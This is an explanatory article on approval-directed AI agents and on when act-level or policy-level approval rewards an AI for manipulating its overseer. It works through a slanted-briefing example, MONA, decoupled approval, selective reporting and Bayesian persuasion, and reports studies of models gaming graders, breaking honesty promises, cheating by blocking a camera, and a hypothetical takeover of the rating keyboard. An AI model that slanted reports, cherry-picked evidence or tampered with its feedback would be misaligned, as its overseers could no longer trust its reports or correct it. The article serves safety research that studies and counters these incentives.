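# Incentives to manipulate overseers when approval is given to single acts or to whole policies

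## What does it mean to approve an act, and to approve a policy?

An approval-directed agent picks the option it expects its overseer to rate most highly. The overseer is the person or system whose approval the agent was built or trained to obtain. Researchers working on the safety of capable AI systems proposed the idea as an alternative to the more familiar picture of a machine that pursues its own goal. The idea also roughly describes much of current AI training, in which people (or models standing in for them) rate a system's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.

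An overseer's ratings depend on her beliefs and standards, and the agent's acts can change both. The agent can therefore get better ratings by doing better work or by changing her. How much it gains by changing her depends partly on what she rates and when. Under act-level approval, she rates single acts as they happen, normally using the beliefs she holds at the time. Under policy-level approval, she gives one rating to a whole policy, meaning a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation it might meet. She bases that rating on the beliefs and values she held at a fixed time before the agent acted.

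### Hugh and Arthur

The standard statement of approval-direction is *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014). Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh doesn't have to rate any actions for this to work. If Arthur contains a system that can assign probabilities to English sentences, Arthur can use it to estimate what rating between 0 and 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur does this for every action and chooses the one with the highest rating. In a harder version, Arthur has to learn what "approval" means from examples, and approval is defined separately for each time step. At step T, Arthur takes the action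 a that maximises approval[T](a). The clock then advances, Arthur records a new observation, and Hugh may enter some real ratings.

A goal-directed chess program looks for moves that win, whereas Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would consider good after long thought. Arthur therefore takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. Christiano accepted this limitation and hoped to reduce it by giving Hugh more time, computing power and assistants.

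Approving an act involves judging its likely consequences, so Hugh should rate one action above another whenever he expects it to turn out better. How he sets the ratings matters even if nobody can influence him. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge, thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the option that is actually best and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives despite the risk. Christiano proposed that Hugh penalize the risk itself or give a very low rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses, and probably do both.

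Oesterheld (2019) formalizes the arrangement in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. The agent acts, and the overseer then scores the act by expected utility, which is the sum of the values she places on the possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is given the act and whatever she has observed of the world. She may know almost everything about the outcome from her observations, or she may have little to go on except the act. Oesterheld notes that Christiano thought it crucial that the overseer look only at the act, not its consequences.

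Later writers have described the proposal in slightly different ways. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) describes an agent that maximises approval of individual actions and does not plan to maximise approval overall. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) refers to plans instead of actions. The human as she is now evaluates each plan, so a plan to brainwash her gets a low score because she has not been brainwashed yet. But if a plan carried out on Monday changes her, the changed human evaluates Tuesday's plans. A fixed earlier standpoint would instead use her judgment as of Monday morning, before she was changed.

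### The two objectives

It helps to write the two objectives side by side.

**Act-level approval.** At each time t, choose the act a with the highest value of

E[ R(a, Bₜ) ]

where Bₜ stands for the beliefs and standards the overseer has at time t, and R(a, Bₜ) is the rating she would give to a with those beliefs and standards. The agent takes an expectation because it is unsure what she would answer.

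**Policy-level approval.** Once, before the agent starts, choose the policy π with the highest value of

V₀(π) = Σ P₀(w | π) · U₀(w)

and then, in every situation, do what π prescribes. Here w is a complete course of events, P₀(w | π) is the probability the overseer gave it before the agent acted, supposing the agent follows π, and U₀(w) is the value she placed on it then. The sum runs over every course of events.

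The formulas differ mainly in their subscripts. Bₜ comes after everything the agent did before time t, while P₀ and U₀ come before all of it. The policy-level formula is an idealisation, because no human overseer works through every course of events. In practice, she would read or hear an account of a policy and give it a number.

The act-level formula as written describes a myopic agent, which maximises only the rating of its present act. A farsighted agent maximises the sum of its present and future ratings.

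Decision theorists call the kind of choice in the policy-level formula updateless. An updateless choice is the one that looks best under a fixed prior, meaning the beliefs someone holds before the evidence arrives, rather than under posterior beliefs, which take the evidence into account. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory as a general account of rational choice, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a procedure very close to the one above. Before looking at any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It keeps the best mapping and, when an input arrives, returns the output that mapping assigns to it.

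An updateless agent can still respond to news, because its policy can include instructions such as "if the figures arrive late, warn her". Only the standard for comparing policies stays fixed as news arrives.

The LessWrong forum's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates why someone might choose this way with the case of Alice, who threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so judging at that point, she should let it go. Judging before the theft, she may find it well worth being a person who carries out threats, because Bob seldom steals from such people. Her values are the same in both cases, but she ranks the options differently because she is judging at a different time.

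Fixing the standpoint and rating whole policies are separate changes, and the same page gives an example in which only rating whole policies helps. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other side of the coin. An agent that picks each act separately, even from a fixed prior, can take $10 if it expects that it would have taken $10 on seeing the other side. An agent that compares whole policies takes $20, because "take $20 either way" beats "take $10 either way".

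In policy-level approval, the fixed prior is the overseer's, not the agent's. Demski also explored this idea under the name "policy alignment".

Approval is policy-level only if the overseer judges the policy itself, once, from the earlier standpoint. Oesterheld points out that reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a system by reward, usually selects policies rather than individual acts, because the worth of an act depends on how the agent will handle the situations that follow. But if the algorithm scores each policy by adding up ratings that the overseer gives day by day, with the beliefs she holds on each day, then she is giving act-level approval to a farsighted agent.

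### A briefing and a day's work

The two kinds of approval can differ, as in this invented case. An assistant works for an overseer for two days. On day 1 it writes her a briefing, which can be plain or slanted. On day 2 it does a piece of work, which is the same whichever briefing it wrote.

On day 1 the overseer rates the briefing, giving 6 to a plain one and 5 to a slanted one. On day 2 she rates the work, giving it 4 if she read the plain briefing and 9 if she read the slanted one, because the slanted briefing lowered her standards. For example, it may have exaggerated how hard the day-2 job would be, so that ordinary work now looks impressive.

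Alternatively, somebody fully describes the two policies to her before day 1, "plain briefing, then the work" and "slanted briefing, then the work", and asks her to score them. She gives the plain policy a 7 and the slanted policy a 2.

| What she rates, and when | Plain briefing | Slanted briefing |
|---|---|---|
| The briefing, on day 1 | 6 | 5 |
| The same work, on day 2 | 4 | 9 |
| The whole policy, before day 1 | 7 | 2 |

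The bottom row shows how she scores the two days taken together, by the standards she has before she receives either briefing. These scores are not totals of the daily ratings. The later overseer, who rates the work on day 2, is the same woman after the assistant's acts have had a chance to affect her.

### Manipulation and honest informing

Both briefings change what she believes, as any useful briefing would. Manipulation therefore has to be defined more narrowly than influence, as changing an overseer's beliefs or standards because this raises approval, without making them more accurate.

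Suppose the plain briefing truthfully reports that half the data for the day-2 job is missing, and the overseer judges the work more kindly as a result. Her approval rises because she understands the job better, so the assistant has informed her. If the assistant instead overstates the difficulty to earn a better rating tomorrow, it has manipulated her. If it overstates the difficulty because it misread a spreadsheet, she is just as misled, but the assistant has made a mistake rather than manipulated her.

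Most of the literature draws roughly this line, though the wording varies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts and sound reasons, which succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation, in the same paper, gets around the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on awareness. It describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and treats the boundary with legitimate influence as contested.

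Whether an overseer notices an influence is a doubtful test of whether it is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, though both are hard to miss. Likewise, an overseer might notice that a briefing is slanted, and her expectations might still drift. The encyclopedia sorts most accounts of manipulation into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. A definition based on accuracy is closest to trickery. It excludes the separate problem of coercion, as when an agent threatens its overseer into writing "10" without changing her opinion of the work.

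Every sentence of a briefing can be true while the selection leaves the overseer with a worse picture than she had before, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about nudges that consist purely of information. The test for accuracy therefore has to apply to the beliefs she ends up with, not to each sentence separately. Standards are harder to test, since it is often unclear what would make a standard accurate. This hardly matters in the briefing case, because her standard drops as a result of a false belief about how hard the job is. The definition gives less guidance when an agent changes what she cares about without telling her anything false.

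### An incentive is not a motive

The word "because" in that definition also raises the question of whether the agent is aiming at approval at all. The numbers in the briefing example show what an agent could gain, but we can't tell from them what any actual agent is trying to do.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable, such as the overseer's standards, if its acts can affect its score through that variable. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. The incentive exists where a path runs from the agent's act through the variable to its score. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts that change the user, and that change affects later rewards. If the system optimises the sum of rewards, it has an incentive to change the user.

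A system with an incentive to manipulate its overseers may never act on it. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons, including too little data, training or capability. Manipulation can also appear when the objective doesn't reward it, because language models learn from human text, some of which is manipulative. Removing the incentive therefore removes one cause of manipulative behaviour, probably an important one, but leaves others.

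When a system does behave as its incentives suggest, several motives could explain it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe three kinds that training could favour about equally:

- a system may want reward, or something close to it;
- it may want something else in the long run and collect reward so that its developers keep it and deploy it;
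- it may have only a patchwork of narrower habits that happened to score well.

Any of these kinds of assistant could write the slanted briefing. The one with a patchwork of habits might have picked up an overdramatic style that raters liked, without considering day 2.

We can't tell these assistants apart from ratings alone, but experiments can narrow the possibilities. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards. They then checked whether the model's behaviour followed the implanted belief. They used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise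 to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late checkpoint's behaviour evidently depended on what it believed the grader wanted, which is much better evidence of a motive than a high score would be. The behaviour still falls short of manipulation, because the model was serving the preferences it attributed to the grader and could not change them in this test.

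## When does approval given act by act reward changing the overseer's later judgment?

Whether the assistant gains by slanting its briefing depends on which ratings it is trying to raise. A farsighted assistant adds up the ratings from both days. The plain briefing earns it 6 + 4 = 10 and the slanted one 5 + 9 = 14, so it slants the briefing. A myopic assistant has an overseer who is just as easy to mislead, but it compares only the ratings of the briefing itself, 6 against 5, so it writes the plain one.

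The assistant can gain from slanting even if it gives future ratings little weight. Suppose it values a point of tomorrow's rating at a fraction γ of a point today. Slanting lowers today's rating by 1 point and raises tomorrow's by 5, so the assistant gains whenever 5γ is more than 1, or γ is above 0.2. On a longer job the threshold would be lower, because the overseer's lowered standards would keep raising the ratings on later days.

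### How far ahead the agent looks

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case. In its model, a person rates each step using the preferences and beliefs he has at that step, and the agent's acts can change both. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The system's total reward is therefore zero after two steps and positive from the third step on.

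They also prove a theorem for a simple class of cases, in which the person has two possible states of mind and can't go back once the agent has moved him from one to the other. If the agent can get a higher average rating per step after the change than it ever could without it, and it looks far enough ahead, then every optimal policy brings about the change. The agent loses reward only once, in making the change, and gains at every later step, so over enough steps the total gain exceeds any loss.

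"Influence" in this theorem is broader than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues count an agent as influencing someone if that person's preferences or beliefs develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing, so a good teacher also influences students. The theorem therefore shows that a farsighted agent has reason to change its overseer's preferences or beliefs when doing so increases its reward, but not whether the change makes the overseer's beliefs worse.

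A myopic agent can be less safe than a farsighted one, as an example in the same paper shows. A reader rates clickbait highly when he sees it but trusts the recommendations less afterwards. A myopic system picks clickbait every time, while a farsighted one would account for the later drop in ratings and stop. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the incentive for manipulation that lowers approval now and raises it later, but it can create an incentive for manipulation that raises approval immediately and reduces it over time.

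Rating smaller pieces of work also does little to help if later ratings still count towards earlier acts. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, argue that rating individual actions removes the incentive to tamper with users' preferences. An action may still change what a user wants later, but training doesn't favour that change because it doesn't affect the action's own rating. This argument holds as long as each rating counts only for the act it describes. If training adds the ratings up, the agent is farsighted however small the pieces are.

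### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The agent optimizes only its present rating, while the overseer considers an act's future consequences when she decides what rating to give.

Write sᵢ for the situation at step i, aᵢ for the act and r for the reward, which here is a rating.

**Ordinary reinforcement learning.** Choose acts to maximise

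r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all later steps j.

**MONA.** Choose the act that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the act improves prospects for the rest of the task. Her rating of 6 for the plain briefing might consist of 2 for clear writing and 4 for the help she expects from it tomorrow. The assistant then has a reason to write something that will be useful tomorrow, even though it is maximizing only today's rating.

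The drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans whose point the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only later that it was brilliant, so an overseer rating each move as it was played would probably have rated it poorly. How much the agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If rᴬ equals the reward that an ideal policy would collect after the act, the myopic agent behaves optimally.

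The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, is about control incentives. A control incentive exists when a path in a causal influence diagram runs from the act through a variable to the score.

By the theorem, an ordinary agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive over every state and every reward from step i to the end of the task. A MONA agent has one only over sᵢ and over the two parts of its present reward, rᴵ and rᴬ. (The diagram has an arrow from the act to sᵢ, so sᵢ here means the situation as the act leaves it, which is the situation the overseer rates.)

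To prove this, one follows the arrows. The act affects the present state, which affects the next, and so on to any later reward:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

An ordinary agent's score includes rⱼ, so the agent has a control incentive over everything on the path to rⱼ. For a MONA agent at step i, the score excludes rⱼ and everything downstream of it. Only the short paths from aᵢ through sᵢ to rᴵ and rᴬ affect the score.

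In the briefing case, the overseer's lowered standards are part of the state on day 2. A slanted briefing would still lower those standards, since the arrow from the briefing to that state is still there. But the assistant gains nothing from lowering them on day 1, when it decides what to write.

All this assumes that the overseer gives her approval before she sees how things turned out. If she waits until the end of day 2 to rate the briefing, she rates it by the standards it has lowered, and even a myopic agent has the incentive again. Christiano avoids the same problem by insisting that the overseer look only at the act. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Approval based on the overseer's own forecast is among the safest. The method that depends most on outcomes is to let events run their course and add up the rewards, which makes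 MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Between these, she might finish the task herself and base her approval on the result, in which case the agent gains by nudging her towards particular choices.

It also matters that she forecasts how well things will go, which can differ from how highly she will rate them. Suppose she uses a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, to estimate how many points the assistant will collect over the two days. Traders who notice that a slanted briefing lifts tomorrow's rating will bid up the expected total. She then approves the slanted briefing without knowing why it scored well. Farquhar and colleagues describe this problem for an agent that helps decide on loan applications and could hide an applicant's nationality in its summary.

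The theorem also doesn't cover what happens within a step. If the whole two-day job counts as one act, with one rating at the end, the agent has as much reason to slant the briefing as a farsighted one. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps much too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm in one of them, and they think this could be demanding for a very capable system. They also consider agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead, as a compromise between MONA and ordinary training. In the briefing case, an agent that looks just one extra day ahead would again have reason to slant.

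Even with short steps, a myopic agent can manipulate its overseer by accident. If the slanted briefing had earned 7 on day 1, perhaps for its lively style, the assistant would have written it for that reason alone, and the inflated rating on day 2 would have been a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for such plans, because plans that look good and turn out badly are hard to find by chance. Their experiments so far fit the theory. One used a small simulated world where the agent can block a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that an ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and a MONA agent never did.

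### A briefing that works while she reads it

So far the overseer has rated the slanted briefing before it had any effect on her. Suppose instead that it persuades her as she reads. By the last page she believes that the job is very hard and that the briefing is admirably frank, so she gives it 8. The plain briefing still gets 6. Now the myopic assistant slants its briefing too, without needing any foresight, because the slanted briefing gets the higher score.

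The earlier formula for act-level approval, E[ R(a, Bₜ) ], treated her beliefs as settled before the assistant chose its act. If she rates the act after it has worked on her, the formula becomes

E[ R(a, Bₜ(a)) ]

The act now appears twice, as the thing she rates and as a cause of the frame of mind in which she rates it.

Theorem 3.1 allows for this, since a MONA agent keeps its control incentive over the present state and the present approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that their agent still has reason to make a rater think an act will turn out well. They name sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, as a problem that MONA can't fix. An overseer could ask the agent to explain each act before she rates it, which may help her judge but also gives the agent another chance to win her over. Farquhar and colleagues recommend other methods of oversight for this problem and hope that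 trickery within one step will be easier to spot than a plan spread over many steps.

Much current training can reward a language model for changing its overseers' judgment, because people rate its answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues liken this kind of rating to scoring an agent by the person's final state of mind, and show that such scoring can reward manipulation even when the agent looks only one step ahead. The model can get higher ratings by flattering its raters, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

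Oesterheld's formal model assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, so the agent couldn't mislead the overseer about how hard the job is. Real overseers seldom know that much, so the order of reading and rating matters.

### Rating one act while carrying out another

Decoupled approval is meant to remove the incentive within a single step. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a model in which the agent can interfere with every channel that carries feedback. At each step the agent carries out an act a and asks the overseer about an act k. Her true approval of k in situation s is δ(s, k), and they assume she judges accurately, including about long-term consequences. The agent receives a possibly corrupted version of this number, and the corruption depends on the new situation s′ that act a produces.

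If the corruption could take any form, nothing could be learned from the feedback. An act might, for example, replace every rating with the same number. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds the same amount to every rating in a given situation:

observed rating of k = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

A button that adds 3 points to every score the overseer enters would fit this description, as would a briefing that makes her judge everything more generously.

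In ordinary training, the overseer judges the act the agent has just carried out, so k and a are the same. A myopic agent then learns to maximise δ(s, a) plus the corruption it expects a to cause. In the briefing case, her true approval is 6 for the plain version and 5 for the slanted one, but slanting adds 3 points, so the slanted version scores 8 and the assistant chooses it. Uesato and colleagues prove that whenever some other act leads to different situations from the best act, a large enough corruption in one of those situations will make the agent prefer the other act.

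Under decoupled approval, the agent instead draws two acts independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the act she rated. The table gives her ratings in the briefing case. Its third row covers a complication discussed below.

| Briefing she has read | Her rating of the plain one | Her rating of the slanted one |
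|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 5 |
| Slanted, if it lifts every rating by 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Slanted, if it lifts only ratings of slanted briefings | 6 | 8 |

Ordinary training compares the 6 in the first row with the 8 in the second, two ratings she gives in different frames of mind. Decoupled training uses all four numbers in the first two rows. She rates the plain briefing a point higher whichever briefing she has read, so its average is higher.

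Proposition 7 in the paper turns this into a proof for policy-gradient training, a standard form of reinforcement learning. After each rating, the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(k), which makes the rated act k more likely, and the size of the shift is proportional to the rating. With corrupted ratings, the average shift is

E[ (δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k) ] + E[ c(s′) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k) ]

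The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all acts always add up to 1. When each act is weighted by its probability under the policy, the shifts that raise some probabilities cancel the shifts that lower others. The corruption therefore does not change the average shift, which is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings.

We can average the corruption separately only because the executed act, which determines s′, was drawn independently of k. In ordinary training, the executed act is k itself, so the corruption varies with ∇ log π(k) and we can't average it separately.

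Suppose the assistant starts by choosing each briefing half the time, and increasing its single parameter makes the plain one more likely, so that ∇ log π is +½ for plain and −½ for slanted. Ordinary training gives an average shift of ½ × 6 × ½ − ½ × 8 × ½ = −0.5, towards slanting. Decoupled training gives ¼ × ½ × (6 + 9 − 5 − 8) = +0.25, towards plain, which is the same shift that uncorrupted ratings of 6 and 5 give.

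The proof depends entirely on the assumption that corruption raises all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, and point to "self-aggrandizing" acts, which raise their own ratings in particular. A slanted briefing might well do this by persuading the overseer that a good briefing should sound alarming. The third row of the table covers this case. Her rating of the plain version stays at 6. She rates the slanted version 5 if she has read the plain one and 8 if she has read the slanted one, so if the assistant slants a fraction q of the time, the slanted version averages 5 + 3q. This exceeds 6 when q is more than a third. Decoupled training therefore makes slanting rarer if q starts below a third and more common if it starts above. The example fits the paper's conjecture that the guarantee may roughly hold if self-aggrandizing acts are rare enough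 at every step.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) interprets decoupled approval in a way that helps explain this weakness. It describes methods that score an act as if some delicate part of the world had come from a separate baseline policy. In decoupled approval, the delicate part is the overseer's feedback, and the baseline is a second sample from the agent's own policy. The agent has therefore already influenced the overseer who rates the act, and if it manipulates often, she will usually have been manipulated.

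Drawing the acts separately can also fail for a statistical reason. Uesato and colleagues tested a second version of their method, built on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each act's rating. In their toy problem, a good act was worth 1, and a corrupting act was worth 0 but added 10 to every rating. Without a correction, the algorithm preferred the corrupting act almost all the time. The agent's policy changes during training, and whenever it favours the corrupting act, the agent both takes that act and asks about it often. The inflated ratings therefore fall mostly on the corrupting act. The problem is solved by giving each rating less weight the more often the agent asks about that act.

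The overseer's job also becomes harder, because she has to judge acts that nobody carried out and imagine where they would have led. Uesato and colleagues think myopia may be enough without decoupling when every opportunity to corrupt the feedback is far from the path a well-behaved agent would take. An assistant that writes to its overseer every day doesn't meet this condition, because each message gives it an opportunity to corrupt the feedback.

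### Would Arthur leave Hugh's ratings alone?

Christiano's Arthur looks only one step ahead, but in the version where Arthur learns from examples, Hugh can enter a value for approval[T](a) at any time after Arthur acts. He can do this for any act a, including acts Arthur never took. Christiano accepted that a clever Arthur would work out that approval[T](a) means whatever number Hugh eventually enters. The worry is that Arthur would then pick an act that gets Hugh to enter a high number.

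Christiano thought that approval given act by act does not reward changing the overseer's later judgment. He contrasted Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it will receive, and wrote that "Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". He added the caveat that Arthur's predictions of the ratings depend on his predictions about himself, since the ratings Hugh enters later depend on what Arthur does now.

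The difference lies in what each agent calculates. Write B(a) for Hugh's frame of mind when he rates, if Arthur does a.

**An agent that maximises its next reward** picks the act a with the highest

E[ R(a, B(a)) ]

**Arthur** picks the act a with the highest

Σ P(a′) · E[ R(a, B(a′)) ]

where the sum runs over every act a′ he might take and P(a′) is how likely he thinks he is to take it. Arthur asks how Hugh will probably rate a, given everything Arthur expects to happen. He doesn't ask how Hugh would rate a if a had changed him. This is the average rating from decoupled approval again, with Arthur's prediction of his own behaviour in place of the second sampled act.

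Christiano illustrated the point with two acts, X and Y. X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates Y 0.1 above X. An agent that maximises its next reward does X, because its rating is then 0.1 higher than if it had done Y. Arthur does Y, whatever he believes about his own future conduct, because Hugh would rate Y above X in any frame of mind. Christiano's claim therefore holds when manipulation raises all ratings equally.

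The caveat matters when the lift favours the manipulative act. In the third row of the table, Hugh is the overseer and q is Arthur's estimate of the chance that Arthur will slant the briefing. Arthur expects 6 for the plain briefing and 5 + 3q for the slanted one. If he is sure he will write the plain one (q = 0), he compares 6 with 5 and writes it. If he is sure he will slant it (q = 1), he compares 6 with 8 and slants it. Either belief leads him to act as he predicted, and the formula doesn't determine which one he will hold. Christiano acknowledged that such a belief could be self-fulfilling and that it was hard to know what a real agent of this kind would do.

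Even the Arthur who slants his briefings isn't doing it to change Hugh. He assumes Hugh will come to like slanted briefings, so he writes what Hugh will later approve of. Christiano was therefore right that Arthur's way of choosing doesn't reward changing the ratings in itself, but Hugh is still misled.

Late ratings make the problem worse. Hugh may fill in approval[T] years after step T, so anything that happens in those years can affect it. A one-step horizon doesn't prevent this. Arthur might predict that some later Arthur will seize the keyboard and give top marks to every act that helped him do so. He would then take those acts now, which would help bring about the takeover.

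Arthur could also learn the wrong idea of approval from Hugh's examples. If Hugh only ever rates acts that Arthur has taken, his ratings fit both what he thinks of an act and what he thinks of it after it has affected him. If Arthur learned the second idea, he would be the reward-maximising agent of the first formula, and would manipulate Hugh whenever he could do it in one step. Ratings of acts Arthur didn't take can distinguish the two ideas, which is one reason Christiano's scheme needs them. Christiano relied more on two other safeguards: keeping each act too small to contain a whole takeover, and having Hugh rate an act as he would have if it had never happened.

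## Can an agent raise its expected approval by choosing what the overseer learns?

The slanted briefing exaggerated how hard the job was, but an assistant could also try to raise its ratings without stating anything false, by choosing what its overseer learns, such as which tests it runs or which results it passes on. On average, it gains nothing this way if three conditions hold, though each can fail: the overseer knows how it chooses, her approval rises linearly with her belief, and the assistant can't change the fact that the belief is about.

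### Why selected evidence averages out

An overseer is calibrated if the claims to which she gives a probability of 70% turn out true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Let H be a claim that the agent can't affect, such as "this project is good". The agent settles on a plan for gathering and reporting evidence, and e stands for any report the overseer might receive under that plan. If she knows the plan, her belief after report e is P(H | e), and her average later belief is

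Σ P(e) · P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The first equality is the rule for conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one report will arrive, so the cases "H and e" together make up all the cases in which H is true. Since the agent can't affect H, every plan gives the same P(H), which is the overseer's present belief.

Suppose a project has a 0.5 chance of being good. A test comes out positive 80% of the time if the project is good and 40% of the time if it is bad, so 60% of the time overall. A positive result raises the overseer's belief that the project is good to 0.4/0.6 = ⅔, and a negative one lowers it to 0.1/0.4 = ¼. Her average belief after the test is 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × ¼ = 0.5, the same as before it. If her rating is ten times her belief, the agent expects a 5 whether or not it runs the test.

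Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the same short proof. He points out that nobody can therefore devise a plan that will, on average, make them more confident of a fixed proposition. A plan that is likely to raise their confidence a little must also have some chance of lowering it a lot.

If the agent and the overseer disagree about the project, the agent can expect the test to change her belief on average. *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics paper, proves that under certain conditions people expect better information to bring someone else's average belief closer to their own. An agent that gives the project a 0.8 chance of being good expects a positive result 72% of the time, so it expects the test to raise the overseer's belief from 0.5 to 0.55. An agent that gives the project a 0.2 chance expects the test to lower her belief to 0.45, so it would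 rather not run the test.

Hiding a bad result doesn't help the agent if the overseer knows that it has a result to show. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) recounts a classic argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom that firms have to disclose the quality of their products because rational customers infer the worst from silence. Likewise, an agent with a positive result would show it, so the overseer can treat silence as a negative result and lower her belief to ¼ anyway.

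### The best of three tries

Now the agent runs the test three times and reports one result, choosing a positive one if it has any. A good project produces at least one positive result with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. Averaging these probabilities gives an 88.8% chance that the agent has a positive result to report.

An overseer who thinks it ran a single test still moves to ⅔ after a positive report and ¼ after a negative one. Her average belief is now

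0.888 × ⅔ + 0.112 × ¼ = 0.62

The agent has raised the overseer's average belief from 0.50 to 0.62 by reporting only true results. With more tries, the average would approach ⅔, because the agent would almost always find a positive result. The overseer is no longer calibrated. Only 56% of the projects she gives a ⅔ chance of being good are actually good.

If she knows about the three tries, a positive report raises her belief only to 0.56, and a negative one lowers it to 0.04. Her average belief is again 0.5. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that selects the information a person sees, and similarly separates naive readers from sophisticated ones.

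An unaware overseer cannot notice the problem from a single report. Yudkowsky's essay cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 that their accusers took both fear and calm as proof of guilt. Spee saw many cases, so he could see that every kind of behaviour led to the same verdict. Someone who followed one trial would have heard only half of this reasoning. The overseer is in the same position unless she knows the agent's reporting policy and can therefore tell what it would have reported if the tests had gone differently.

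### A judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing

If the overseer's approval jumps at a threshold, an agent can raise its expected approval by choosing what she learns, even when she knows its policy. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both initially believe there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if she comes to believe that probability is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the outcome of the investigation truthfully.

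With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, so the judge's probability of guilt after an incriminating result is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. Otherwise she is sure the defendant is innocent and acquits.

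The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she reasons correctly. Her average belief that a defendant is guilty is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor has doubled the convictions by making the incriminating result just strong enough to convict and having it apply to as many defendants as possible.

The expected-belief result limits how often the prosecutor can win approval. If the overseer starts with belief p and approves only when her belief reaches a higher threshold t, honest evidence can lead her to approve at most p/t of the time. Approving more often would push her average belief above p, since each approval requires a belief of at least t. For the prosecutor, the limit is 0.3/0.5 = 60%, which he reaches.

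The table applies this to the project, with an overseer who approves if her belief is at least 0.6.

| What the agent does | Her average belief | How often she approves |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no test | 0.50 | 0% |
| Reveals the whole truth | 0.50 | 50% |
| Runs one test and reports it | 0.50 | 60% |
| Reports the best of three, and she knows | 0.50 | 0% |
| Designs the most persuasive investigation, and she knows | 0.50 | 83% |
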